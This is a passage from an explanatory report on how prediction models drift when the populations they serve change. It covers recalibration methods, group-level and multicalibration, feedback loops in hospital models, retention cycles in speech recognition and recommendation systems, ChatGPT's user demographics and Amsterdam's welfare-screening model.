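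These tests count re-estimated coefficients, which suits regression but not a random forest. In 2019 Davis and colleagues published a test that compares prediction errors instead, so it works for both. As Feng explains, the operator prepares several updates, from no change to a new model, and measures how much worse each predicts than the new model. The test selects the simplest update that is not significantly worse. Suppose the p-value is 0.001 for a new intercept and 0.06 for a new intercept and slope. At the 5% level, changing only the intercept is significantly worse than using the new model, but changing both is not, so the operator changes both.

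In simulations, the test generally recommended no update when the population had not changed, an intercept correction when only outcome rates had changed, and refitting when the links between features and outcomes had changed. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a later study in which Davis and colleagues used the test to maintain a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the test led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The resulting model was better calibrated than both the original model and a model retrained every year.

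Both procedures choose the simpler update when there isn't enough evidence for a more complex one. This protects against overfitting, but with few recent cases, the difference between a poor update and the best one may not be statistically significant. In a case study of veterans' admissions, small samples led Davis and colleagues' test to recommend updates that later proved too simple. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating was better than none, but that Vergouwe and colleagues' procedure never did better than plain recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

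### SCORE2 and population statistics

Recalibration doesn't always require a new set of patients with known outcomes. SCORE2, published in 2021, estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease for Europeans aged 40 to 69. Its developers estimated the effects of smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol from 45 long-term studies. They then recalibrated the model for four groups of countries, from low to very high risk, mostly with public statistics:

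1. They took cardiovascular death rates by age and sex from World Health Organization data.
2. They multiplied these by the estimated ratio of all cardiovascular events to deaths, because national statistics record deaths better than events that people survive.
3. They worked out the average risk that the uncorrected model would predict for each age group, given typical blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol in those countries.
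4. They fitted an intercept, a, and a slope, b, that bring these predictions into line with the expected rates, separately for men and women.

The correction uses a scale suited to events over time instead of log odds:

new risk = 1 − exp(−exp(a + b × ln(−ln(1 − old risk)))).

For 50-year-old men who smoke and have the same blood pressure and cholesterol, the corrected risk ranges from 5.9% in low-risk countries to 14.0% in very high-risk ones. If death rates fall, the developers can repeat the correction without following new patients for ten years.

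The method corrects the average risk for a country's men or women, but not for groups within them. A man who moves from a very high-risk country to a low-risk one gets a much lower predicted risk on the day he arrives, although his actual risk has probably not changed that fast. If a country takes in many such migrants, its overall death rate may hardly change, and the recalibrated model will still understate their risk.

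### When the average is right and the groups are wrong

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. The established group, now 80% of cases, has an actual rate of 10%, but a new group, the other 20%, has a rate of 30%. The overall rate is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The operator notices that the average prediction is too low and raises the model's intercept by ln[(0.14 / 0.86) / (0.10 / 0.90)] = 0.38.

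| | Established group (80%) | New group (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Original prediction | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one intercept correction | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| After a correction for each group | 10% | 30% | 14% |

The update corrects the average prediction, but the model now overestimates risk for the established group and still predicts less than half the actual risk for the new group. If the operator acts on predicted risks of 12% or more, the original model flags nobody and the updated model flags everybody, when only the new group should be flagged.

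Correcting the slope or using a flexible curve would not help, because both groups have the same original prediction. Retraining or reweighting helps only if the model's inputs distinguish the groups.

Recalibration by group gives each group, g, its own intercept:

z_new = a_g + z.

In the example, the intercept correction is 0 for the established group and 1.35 for the new one, which multiplies the new group's odds by about 3.9. Corrections by group also stay accurate for longer than a single correction. If the new group grows to 40% of cases and neither group changes internally, the overall rate rises to 18%, which makes the single correction out of date again but doesn't affect the corrections by group.

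Correcting each group separately leaves fewer cases for each correction. If 200 of 1,000 recent cases come from the new group and its estimated rate is 30%, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 24% to 37%. With only 20 cases from the group, the range would be about 14% to 53%. If the true rate is 30%, an estimate from 20 cases would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, while the single correction would be off by 16. But if the true rate were 16%, the estimate would typically be off by about 8 points and the single correction by only 2.

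A common solution is partial pooling, which sets each group's correction between the group's own estimate and the overall one, and moves it closer to the group's own as cases accumulate. This reduces noise, but the smallest groups get the least correction of their own, even when they differ most. A single update for everyone is also biased towards large groups, as the updates in the veterans' hospitals probably were towards men. Separate corrections are not always necessary, though. In the malnutrition study, logistic recalibration improved calibration across patient subgroups as well as overall.

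Groups also overlap. A correction for women and another for people over 80 can both look right while women over 80 still get the wrong predictions. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a list, including overlapping ones:

|P(Y = 1 | group g, predicted risk = r) − r| ≤ α,

where α is the error the operator will tolerate. A simple algorithm looks for any combination of group and predicted risk that breaks this rule, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats. If a combination contains a share m of all cases and its average error is d, the shift lowers the mean squared error by m × d². Since that error cannot fall below zero, the process must end.

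Multicalibration needs a lot of data. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 cases. If a group makes up 1% of cases and the operator sorts the group's predictions into ten equal bands, each band contains one in a thousand of all cases, so the operator needs about 140,000 cases in all. Multicalibration also protects only the groups on the list. In the example, it would correct the predictions for both groups if the list included them, but would otherwise allow a prediction of 14% for everyone.

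An accurate prediction can still do harm if a group's higher rate of bad outcomes reflects worse care. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, warns that calibrating to local outcomes may embed inequalities in care. If 30% of the new group die because they reach hospital late, a recalibrated model will give that group a 30% risk of death. This estimate helps them if high-risk patients get extra care, but hurts them if doctors reserve treatment for patients likely to survive.

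### Retraining on the latest patients

One way to update a model for a changed population is to discard old records and retrain on the newest. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested this with data from 496 people under 20 who had type 1 diabetes and wore glucose monitors. Their models used about 11,300 weekly observations to predict whether a person would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week, each lasting at least three hours.

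The researchers split each of four datasets into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch. They compared a model left unchanged after its initial training with three kinds of retraining: on all earlier batches, on the latest batch alone, and on a random sample of all earlier data about the size of one batch. All the models were logistic regressions. The table gives average results. "Arbitrariness" measures how much predictions for the same person vary when the model is refitted to resampled data.

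| Strategy | Discrimination | Sensitivity gap by sex | By age | By carer's education | By family income | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 points | 16 points | 25 points | 19 points | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 points | 17 points | 20 points | 19 points | 0.11 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 17 points | 13 points | 15 points | 17 points | 0.09–0.10 |
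| All earlier data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 points | 12 points | 17 points | 17 points | 0.07–0.08 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch of data consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages only partly support this. Compared with retraining on all earlier data, the gap in sensitivity was wider by age, education and income, but narrower by sex. Compared with not retraining, it was slightly wider by age and no wider by sex, education or income. The evidence on stability is clearer. Models retrained on the latest batch made more arbitrary predictions than those retrained on all earlier data, and about as arbitrary as those of the model that wasn't retrained.

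The random subset is the most informative comparison. It was about as large as the latest batch but gave better discrimination, so the number of observations cannot be the main problem. A batch contained only about 20 patients on average, each observed for many weeks, while a random subset of earlier weeks would usually include more people. Subasri and colleagues' best retraining setting used only the previous 60 days, but this would have covered roughly 2,000 patients in their seven hospitals. Recent data can therefore be enough if it includes enough different people.

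An update can also reverse predictions for individuals without changing the average. In the diabetes data, between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one retraining to the next. For 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, more than a fifth of their predictions flipped. The same was true for 5.4% of children from lower-income families and 3.6% of the others. In a study of 496 people, these differences amount to a handful of children. They are a reason to count flips by group before releasing an update, but weak evidence about which groups will see more of them.

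Bilionis and colleagues also let the system decline to make predictions for patients unlike those in its training data and refer them to a clinician. This generally improved performance on the remaining cases, but the system often declined for 8.4% of patients from lower-income families, compared with 5.3% of the others. Patients from a group that is new to a system are likely to differ from those in its training data, so an operator who uses this safeguard has to make sure that clinicians have time for the extra cases.

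Even with plenty of data, retraining reproduces whatever patterns the new records contain. Motta and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applications in which approval at first depended only on income. They then changed the data so that older applicants tended to have lower incomes and were less likely to be approved at any given income. Retraining for accuracy changed the model's weight on age from 0.01 to −3.45, so it learned to reject older applicants. A model adjusted for equal approval rates became less accurate. The example is artificial, but an operator who retrains on past decisions has to ask whether the model should copy a change in those decisions.

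### Outcomes that the model has changed

Once a model is in use, a correct prediction can look like a mistake because people act on it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of dying without treatment. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 die. In the records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the operator recalibrates the model on these records, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the next 100 such patients will go untreated and 40 will die.

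The recorded death rate for patients with given features is a mixture:

observed rate = t × (risk with treatment) + (1 − t) × (risk without treatment),

where t is the share who receive treatment. Using the model changes t, while a change in the population can alter either risk. The observed rate falls both when patients are healthier and when doctors act on the alerts, so it cannot tell the operator which has happened. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that the problem is built into intensive care, where models predict events that doctors can still prevent. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on such records can remove the very signals that made a model useful.

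In 2023 Vaid and colleagues simulated three situations in hospitals: retraining a model after its use had changed patients' outcomes, building a new model after another had been in use, and using two models at once. *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) reports that they used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. According to the published results, retraining a mortality model once cut its specificity by 9% to 39%, which means many more false alarms. Specificity fell by 8% to 15% when a mortality model was built after a kidney injury model had been in use. The researchers had to assume how often doctors follow a prediction and how well treatment works, so the loss in a real hospital could be quite different.

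Contaminated outcomes can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

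An invented example shows why monitoring might miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. When the hospital treated everyone, 55% of patients survived and the model's discrimination was 0.65. After the hospital follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival falls to 45%, but discrimination rises to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. Calibration would reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But if the operator responds by recalibrating, even separately for each group, the model will correctly predict 20% and calibration will no longer reveal the harm.

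Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without extreme assumptions about treatment. When a treatment helps every kind of patient and doctors reserve it for those with a good prognosis, the model's discrimination stays the same or rises, even though the patients who lose treatment do worse. When doctors instead give a helpful treatment to high-risk patients, discrimination falls because using the model has improved those patients' outcomes. They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, and is therefore useless for decisions. The proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They still show that neither good discrimination nor good calibration after deployment proves that a model benefits patients.

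### Getting outcomes that an update can use

Records from before deployment are free of the model's influence, but they describe the old population. An operator who wants to update the model for a changed population needs recent outcomes, and has to separate the model's effect on those outcomes from the effect of the demographic change.

One way is to record who received a prediction and what staff did about it. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. With these records, the operator can try to estimate each patient's risk without treatment. This requires data on every important reason doctors treated some patients and not others, and enough similar patients who went untreated. If doctors treat every patient above the threshold, there are no untreated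 patients above it for comparison.

Another way is to keep a holdout set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the predictions. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, and the operator can use them to update it. Patients who received a high score but no treatment are not a substitute for a random group, because doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them. A larger holdout set gives a more accurate update but denies more patients any benefit the model provides.

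A randomised trial that compares care with and without the model shows whether patients do better, which is the more important question. In the radiotherapy example, a trial would have shown the hospital that survival fell. However, a trial takes time, and its result applies to the population and treatments of that period.

Holdout sets are least practical for small groups. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients a month holds out 10% of them. A group that makes up 5% of patients would add five people a month to the holdout set. If 10% of them have the outcome, the group would have one event every two months. Collecting the 36 events needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would take six years. Several hospitals could share a holdout set, but only if the group's patients and the care they receive are similar enough to combine.

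## What if people whom a system serves badly leave, or never use it?

An operator learns about its population from the cases its system handles, so its records leave out people who gave up on the system or never managed to use it. If a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding one group of speakers, many of them will stop using it. The records will then include fewer of them, and the overall error rate may fall. Retraining on those records can make the system even worse for those who stay. Researchers have directly measured many systems that serve some groups worse than others, but the evidence for the full cycle comes from mathematical models and simulations.

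### How a group disappears from the data

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the cycle as a series of rounds:

1. The operator trains a model to minimise the average error among current users.
2. Each group experiences its own error rate, which depends partly on how much of the training data came from that group.
3. Some users leave, and groups with higher error rates lose a larger share of their members. New users join.
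4. The operator retrains the model on the users it has now.

For each group,

users next round = users now × retention rate + new users,

where the retention rate falls as the group's error rate rises. In the simplest version, the share of a group that leaves equals its error rate.

Suppose a voice assistant has a single setting, such as how long it waits for a speaker to continue, and two groups need different values. Retraining moves the setting to the average of what current users need, so it is closer to the larger group's value. Each group's error rate is 5% plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the setting and the value the group needs. That penalty equals 30% times the square of the other group's share of current users. The service starts with 8,000 users from the larger group and 2,000 from the smaller one. In every round, 400 more people join from the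 larger group and 100 from the smaller one, which matches the 80:20 mix of the intended population.

At the start, the smaller group's error rate is 5% + 30% × 0.8² = 24.2%. After one round, the smaller group has 2,000 × 0.758 + 100 = 1,616 users, and the larger group has 8,000 × 0.938 + 400 = 7,904. The smaller group's share has fallen to 17%, and retraining raises that group's error rate to 5% + 30% × 0.83² = 25.7%.

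| | Smaller group's users | Its share of all users | Its error rate | Larger group's error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 20.0% | 24.2% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| After round 1 | 1,616 | 17.0% | 25.7% | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| After round 2 | 1,301 | 14.2% | 27.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| After round 3 | 1,049 | 11.9% | 28.3% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Long run | 305 | 3.7% | 32.8% | 5.0% | 6.1% |

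The overall error rate falls by more than a third while the smaller group's service gets steadily worse. An operator who weighted the two groups by their shares of the intended population would see the overall error rate rise from 9.8% to 10.6%. Retraining is only part of the cause, since without it the smaller group's share of users would still fall to about 6% because its members would leave faster than the larger group's.

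One group can fall behind even if both start out equal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with 1,000 users each, and the model was similarly accurate for both. By chance, one group ended up with slightly fewer users. Retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the smaller one.

They prove that an equal start is unstable if improving the model for one group harms the other enough, and if users react strongly enough to errors. In one of their examples, the groups need settings of −1 and +1, the loss is the squared distance from the setting a group needs, and a fraction e^(−loss) of its users stays each round. The midpoint serves both groups equally, but a slight imbalance in their numbers grows by about 10% a round until the model suits only one of them. If both groups needed the same setting, the imbalance would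 shrink to nothing.

### Training for the worst-off group

One remedy is to minimise the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error. In the voice assistant example, this moves the setting to the midpoint and gives both groups an error rate of 12.5%. But many operators do not know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation, which considers every reweighting of the current users within a limit and minimises the loss under the worst one. The operator sets the limit by choosing α, the smallest group share it wants to protect. The limit is then (1/α − 1)² in chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far the reweighted population is from the current one. No group with a share of at least α can have an average loss above this worst case.

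In practice, the method replaces the average loss with the average of

[max(0, loss − η)]²,

where η is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a case with a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, a loss of 0.7 counts as 0.04 and a loss of 1.0 counts as 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on the people for whom the model does worst, whoever they are. In the two-group simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%, whereas under ordinary training the minority's accuracy collapsed in most runs after about 300 rounds.

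Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained models on five different mixes of the two dialects, with both ordinary and robust training. They then collected 1,000 responses from online workers, each of whom copied ten tweets in one dialect with the system's help and said whether they would keep using it. When the researchers used these answers in their retention model, robust training raised retention for African-American English from 0.70 to 0.85 and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, while results for Standard-American English were slightly worse. However, the researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers may not have written that way themselves. The experiment is good evidence that training affects satisfaction, but the workers only said what they would do, and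 the researchers did not observe anyone leaving a live service.

Because the method works without knowing the groups, training concentrates on whichever cases have the highest loss, even if they were badly recorded or planted by an attacker. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because it may not protect the groups that have suffered discrimination.

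### What later work adds

People's reasons for leaving depend on the service. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes services such as speaker verification, where users stay if the system classifies them correctly, from lending, where applicants stay if the lender approves them. A lender that equalised its error rates across groups could therefore still lose one group faster if it rejected more of that group's applicants.

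A steady group mix also doesn't prove that a system treats everyone well. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people stayed with a model that was somewhat unfair to their group if they had a chance to improve their qualifications. The model did not learn from their behaviour, so the experiment tested only the decision to stay. In an example from *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), the groups' shares are fixed at 70% and 30%, but people change their features to get a better decision. Repeated retraining settles on a model that is right for everyone in the larger group but only 88% of the smaller one.

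Competition can make the outcome better. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) analyse several services that each retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever service works best for them. They prove that in any stable outcome of this process each group uses a single service, and find that more services lead to lower total error. In the voice assistant example, a rival could specialise in the smaller group and serve it with an error rate of 5%. But total error can be low even when a small group's error rate is high, and a rival will specialise in that group only if it finds the group worth serving.

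### Recommendations by age and country

Recommendation systems learn from what people have already watched, read or played, so the largest group of users supplies most of the data. In a simulation in *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025), a single recommender was much less useful to people with niche tastes than to people with mainstream ones.

Results from real records are more mixed. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) compared the quality of recommendations for different ages, using public records of people aged 12 to 65. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items a person really chose appear near the top of a list of 50. The table gives the results for iALS, a common recommendation algorithm. "Older adults" are people aged 50 and over for films and books, but everyone over 29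 for music, because most of the listeners were young.

| | Children | Main age group | Older adults | Children, when the model learned only from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.197 |
| Books | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Music | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.033 |

Children received worse film recommendations than the main age group but better music recommendations. The researchers attribute the music result to children liking popular songs, which the algorithms tend to recommend to everyone. For books, older adults had the lowest scores, while the difference between children and the main age group was not statistically significant. Small groups therefore do not always get poor recommendations, because quality depends on how far their tastes differ from what the algorithm tends to recommend.

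Children supplied less than 3% of the film and book records, and the last column shows that a model trained only on their records served them much worse than one trained on everyone's. This weakens the case for building a separate model for a badly served group, at least while the group is small.

Results broken down only by sex or only by age can also mislead. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that recommendations can be fair across sexes and across ages but extremely unfair to people of a particular sex and age.

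Recommendations can also shift away from music from a listener's own country. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 rounds of music recommendation for about 12,000 listeners. In each round, every listener accepted one of ten recommended songs, and the researchers retrained the model on the result. At first, about 18% of the music people played came from their own country. Under NeuMF, a neural network model, the local share of recommendations ended up 40% lower than that, at about 11%, while the share from the United States rose by 17%. Two of the six models, ItemKNN and LightGCN, roughly preserved the local share on average. But ItemKNN changed individual listeners' mix of countries more than any other model except a simple baseline that recommended the most popular songs.

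Listeners in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy were among the most affected. Nobody in this simulation could leave or refuse all ten songs, so it probably exaggerates how closely people's listening would follow the recommendations. But it shows that a model can change the records of a group's tastes even if nobody in the group leaves. An operator who later retrained on those records would conclude that Finns had lost interest in Finnish music.

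### Speech recognition and people who leave few records

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. After that, only native speakers supply recordings, so the operator may not notice the problem, and retraining on those recordings makes it worse.

Usage records can severely understate the size of a group that a system serves badly. Suppose 5% of the intended population has a speech impairment, and 20% of them use a voice assistant, compared with 80% of everyone else. Their share of users is then 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8), or 1.3%. If they also speak to it half as often as other users, they account for about 0.7% of commands. An operator who used these figures to decide how much to spend on accessibility would be measuring need by usage that past exclusion had reduced.

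The error rate among people who keep using a system can understate the error rate for everyone it is meant to serve. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested speech recognisers on dysarthric speech, which is slurred or slow because of weak or poorly controlled muscles. One of them, Whisper, transcribed speech more accurately when the impairment was mild than when it was severe. If people with severe impairments give up first, the remaining recordings will come mostly from people whose speech the system recognises relatively well.

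Researchers avoid this problem by recruiting speakers instead of relying on usage records. They usually measure the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 recordings of English. The table shows four of the recognisers. The accent and age figures come from different collections of recordings, so they can't be compared.

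| Word error rate | US accent | Indian accent | Aged 18–22 | Aged 46–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, small | 11.5% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Whisper, medium | 8.8% | 13.2% | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| Whisper, large (version 3) | 7.5% | 19.0% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion parameters | 5.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

Replacing the medium Whisper model with the large one would have lowered the overall error rate in the accent recordings from 12.6% to 11.0%, but raised it for Indian-accented speakers from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of the large model's errors on Indian-accented speech were extra words, often a phrase repeated over and over. Among the age groups, speakers aged 46–65 had the highest error rate with the large Whisper model but the lowest with Qwen3-ASR, a newer recogniser built on a large language model. No age group went beyond 65, so these figures are little evidence about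 older speakers.

Evidence about older speakers with illnesses is more specific. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* used recordings of 83 people giving commands to a device. After adjustment for age, Whisper's word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for speakers with dementia than for healthy speakers. Neither age itself nor mild cognitive impairment had a detectable effect on the error rate.

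Whether speech recognisers do worse for non-native speakers depends heavily on who is in the sample. In Ginjala and colleagues' data, the large Whisper model made more errors for people whose first language was English (8.2%) than for those whose first language was Mandarin (3.8%). The researchers attribute this to ethnicity, because the native English speakers in the sample were disproportionately Black or Native American, and all nine recognisers did worst for Black speakers. Dutch recordings show the more familiar pattern of worse results for non-native speakers. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports error rates of 9.5% for adults reading aloud and 23.7% for their continuous speech, in recordings like those the recogniser was trained on, and much higher rates for non-native adults, teenagers and native children. Some attempts to reduce the bias used read speech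 from native speakers, which improved results for native groups but worsened them for others.

### Defaults, individual settings and targets

An operator who finds that a system is driving people away can change the default for everyone, adapt the system to each person, or set targets based on the intended population. The choice can matter a lot, as the voice assistant example shows. In the table, users leave and join at the same rates as before.

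| Setting | Larger group's error rate | Smaller group's error rate | Larger group's users, long run | Smaller group's users, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default fitted to current users | 5.0% | 32.8% | 7,935 | 305 |
| Default fitted to the intended population | 6.2% | 24.2% | 6,452 | 413 |
| Default that equalises error rates | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3,200 | 800 |
| The right setting for each person | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8,000 | 2,000 |

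A new default works from a person's first attempt, before the system knows anything about them, but it applies to everyone. With equal error rates, the smaller group's numbers would more than double, but the service would lose over half of its total users, so a commercial operator would have a strong reason to refuse. Apple faces a similar choice with its voice system, because a default wait long enough for people who stutter would slow the system down for everyone.

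Adapting to each person removes this conflict if the system can learn what the person needs. It also fits the evidence that people within a group differ widely. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested a version of Whisper on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. The average word error rate was 9.9%, but rates ranged from 3.1% to 32.4%. Nine people had rates between 6% and 8.5%, so a few speakers accounted for much of the error.

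A system has to observe people before it can adapt to them. Suppose a voice assistant waits longer for anyone it interrupts at least three times in their first 20 commands. Apple's default interrupted people with a moderate or severe stutter 23.8% of the time on average. At that rate, the rule would find about 89% of them. At the general rate of 3%, it would give about 2% of other people a longer wait they didn't need. But someone who gives up after five commands would never get the longer wait. An option to choose it during set-up would help, if people can find and use that option.

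Developers can also adapt a system to a group before its members start using it. *DARS* (2026) describes generating artificial dysarthric speech and using it to adapt Whisper. In the comparison of recognisers on dysarthric speech, a model trained on such speech did better than Whisper on severe impairments, but Whisper did better on mild ones. Offering both models would serve more people than offering either alone, but the system would still have to determine which one a new user needs.

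An operator can use targets based on the intended population to judge whether any of these changes has worked. In the table, fitting the default to the intended population's average still leaves the smaller group with an error rate of 24.2%, so the target also needs a maximum error rate for each group. Because individuals differ so much, it may also need a limit on how many people have a very high error rate. Three of the 13 speakers had word error rates above 14%, although the average was 9.9%.

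The operator cannot test such targets with usage records, so it has to recruit people who don't use the system or simulate them. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) shows how outsiders can use simulation to study recommendations. The researchers studied YouTube in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, with automated accounts that imitated children and adults who watched videos in Kyrgyz or Russian. They had each account watch ten videos to establish its tastes, then compared YouTube's recommendations. Simulated accounts can reveal what a newcomer would see, but an operator has to ask real people whether they could use the service and why they stopped.

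### ChatGPT's changing users

A consumer service's users can also change quickly because new groups join. In early 2023, roughly 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with feminine names rose from 37% to 52% between January 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that it was still over half in the first quarter of 2026. People over 35 also sent a growing share of messages, although those under 35 still sent the most. What people wanted from the service changed as well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

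Names are an imperfect guide to sex. OpenAI's public data series excludes a name unless more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. The 2025 study used several lists of names, including the US government's annual ranking of baby names, which presumably covers American names better than names from many other countries. But ChatGPT grew fastest in lower-income countries, so the set of people with classifiable names may have changed.

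Suppose OpenAI could classify the names of 60% of users. If 52% of those names were feminine, women's share of all users could be from 31% to 71%, depending on the other 40%. The realistic range is probably much narrower, because people with unclassifiable names are unlikely to be nearly all men or nearly all women. But part of the rise from 37% to 52% could reflect a change in whose names OpenAI could classify. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, counts messages instead of users. A group can send more than half of the messages without making up more than half of the users, so these figures do not continue the same series.

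Developers tune chatbots partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. If those judges have different preferences from the users, the chatbot may suit some users less well than it could. OpenAI's 2025 summary and its report on early 2026 describe how its users changed, but not whose judgements it tuned ChatGPT on or whether it retuned the model in response. So readers cannot tell from the usage figures alone whether the judges' preferences came to match the users' more or less closely.

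Users can also influence later models if their conversations are used for training. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* reports that the 2025 study left out users who had asked OpenAI not to train new models on their data, which implies that OpenAI may train on other people's conversations. If OpenAI gave every message equal weight, young adults would have the most influence, since people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages in 2025.

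Even a fast change in the group mix may alter average preferences only slightly. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men prefer short answers. If women's share of users rises from 37% to 52%, the share of all users who prefer short answers rises from 47.4% to 50.4%. Retuning to the new average would switch the default from long to short answers because of a three-point change, and nearly half of users would still get the length they like less. Letting each person choose the length would help far more users than retuning.

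Retuning could matter more if the groups disagreed more strongly or if newcomers wanted help with different tasks. A developer could find out by comparing its raters' judgements with those of a sample of current users, separately for each group. It would also have to ask people who had tried the chatbot and given up to learn what would suit them.

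## What happened when public agencies applied models to a new population?

Amsterdam corrected a welfare-screening model that was biased against migrants, but in live use the corrected model was biased against Dutch nationals. Dutch probation services spent about seven years using a formula built on data from Swedish prisoners before inspectors found errors in it. US federal prisons review their model every year, and its overall accuracy has held up, but it has increasingly overestimated the risk that Black prisoners will reoffend.

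### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over this first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in more of them. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56.

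Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Even the people investigators cleared must have given someone a reason to investigate them, so the training data contained few ordinary applicants.

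Lighthouse Reports had the city run its tests because privacy law barred the journalists from seeing individual records. The table shows the results for the first model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
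| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The false positive share equals (1 − prevalence) × the false-positive rate, so it depends on the proportion of each group that needed investigating.

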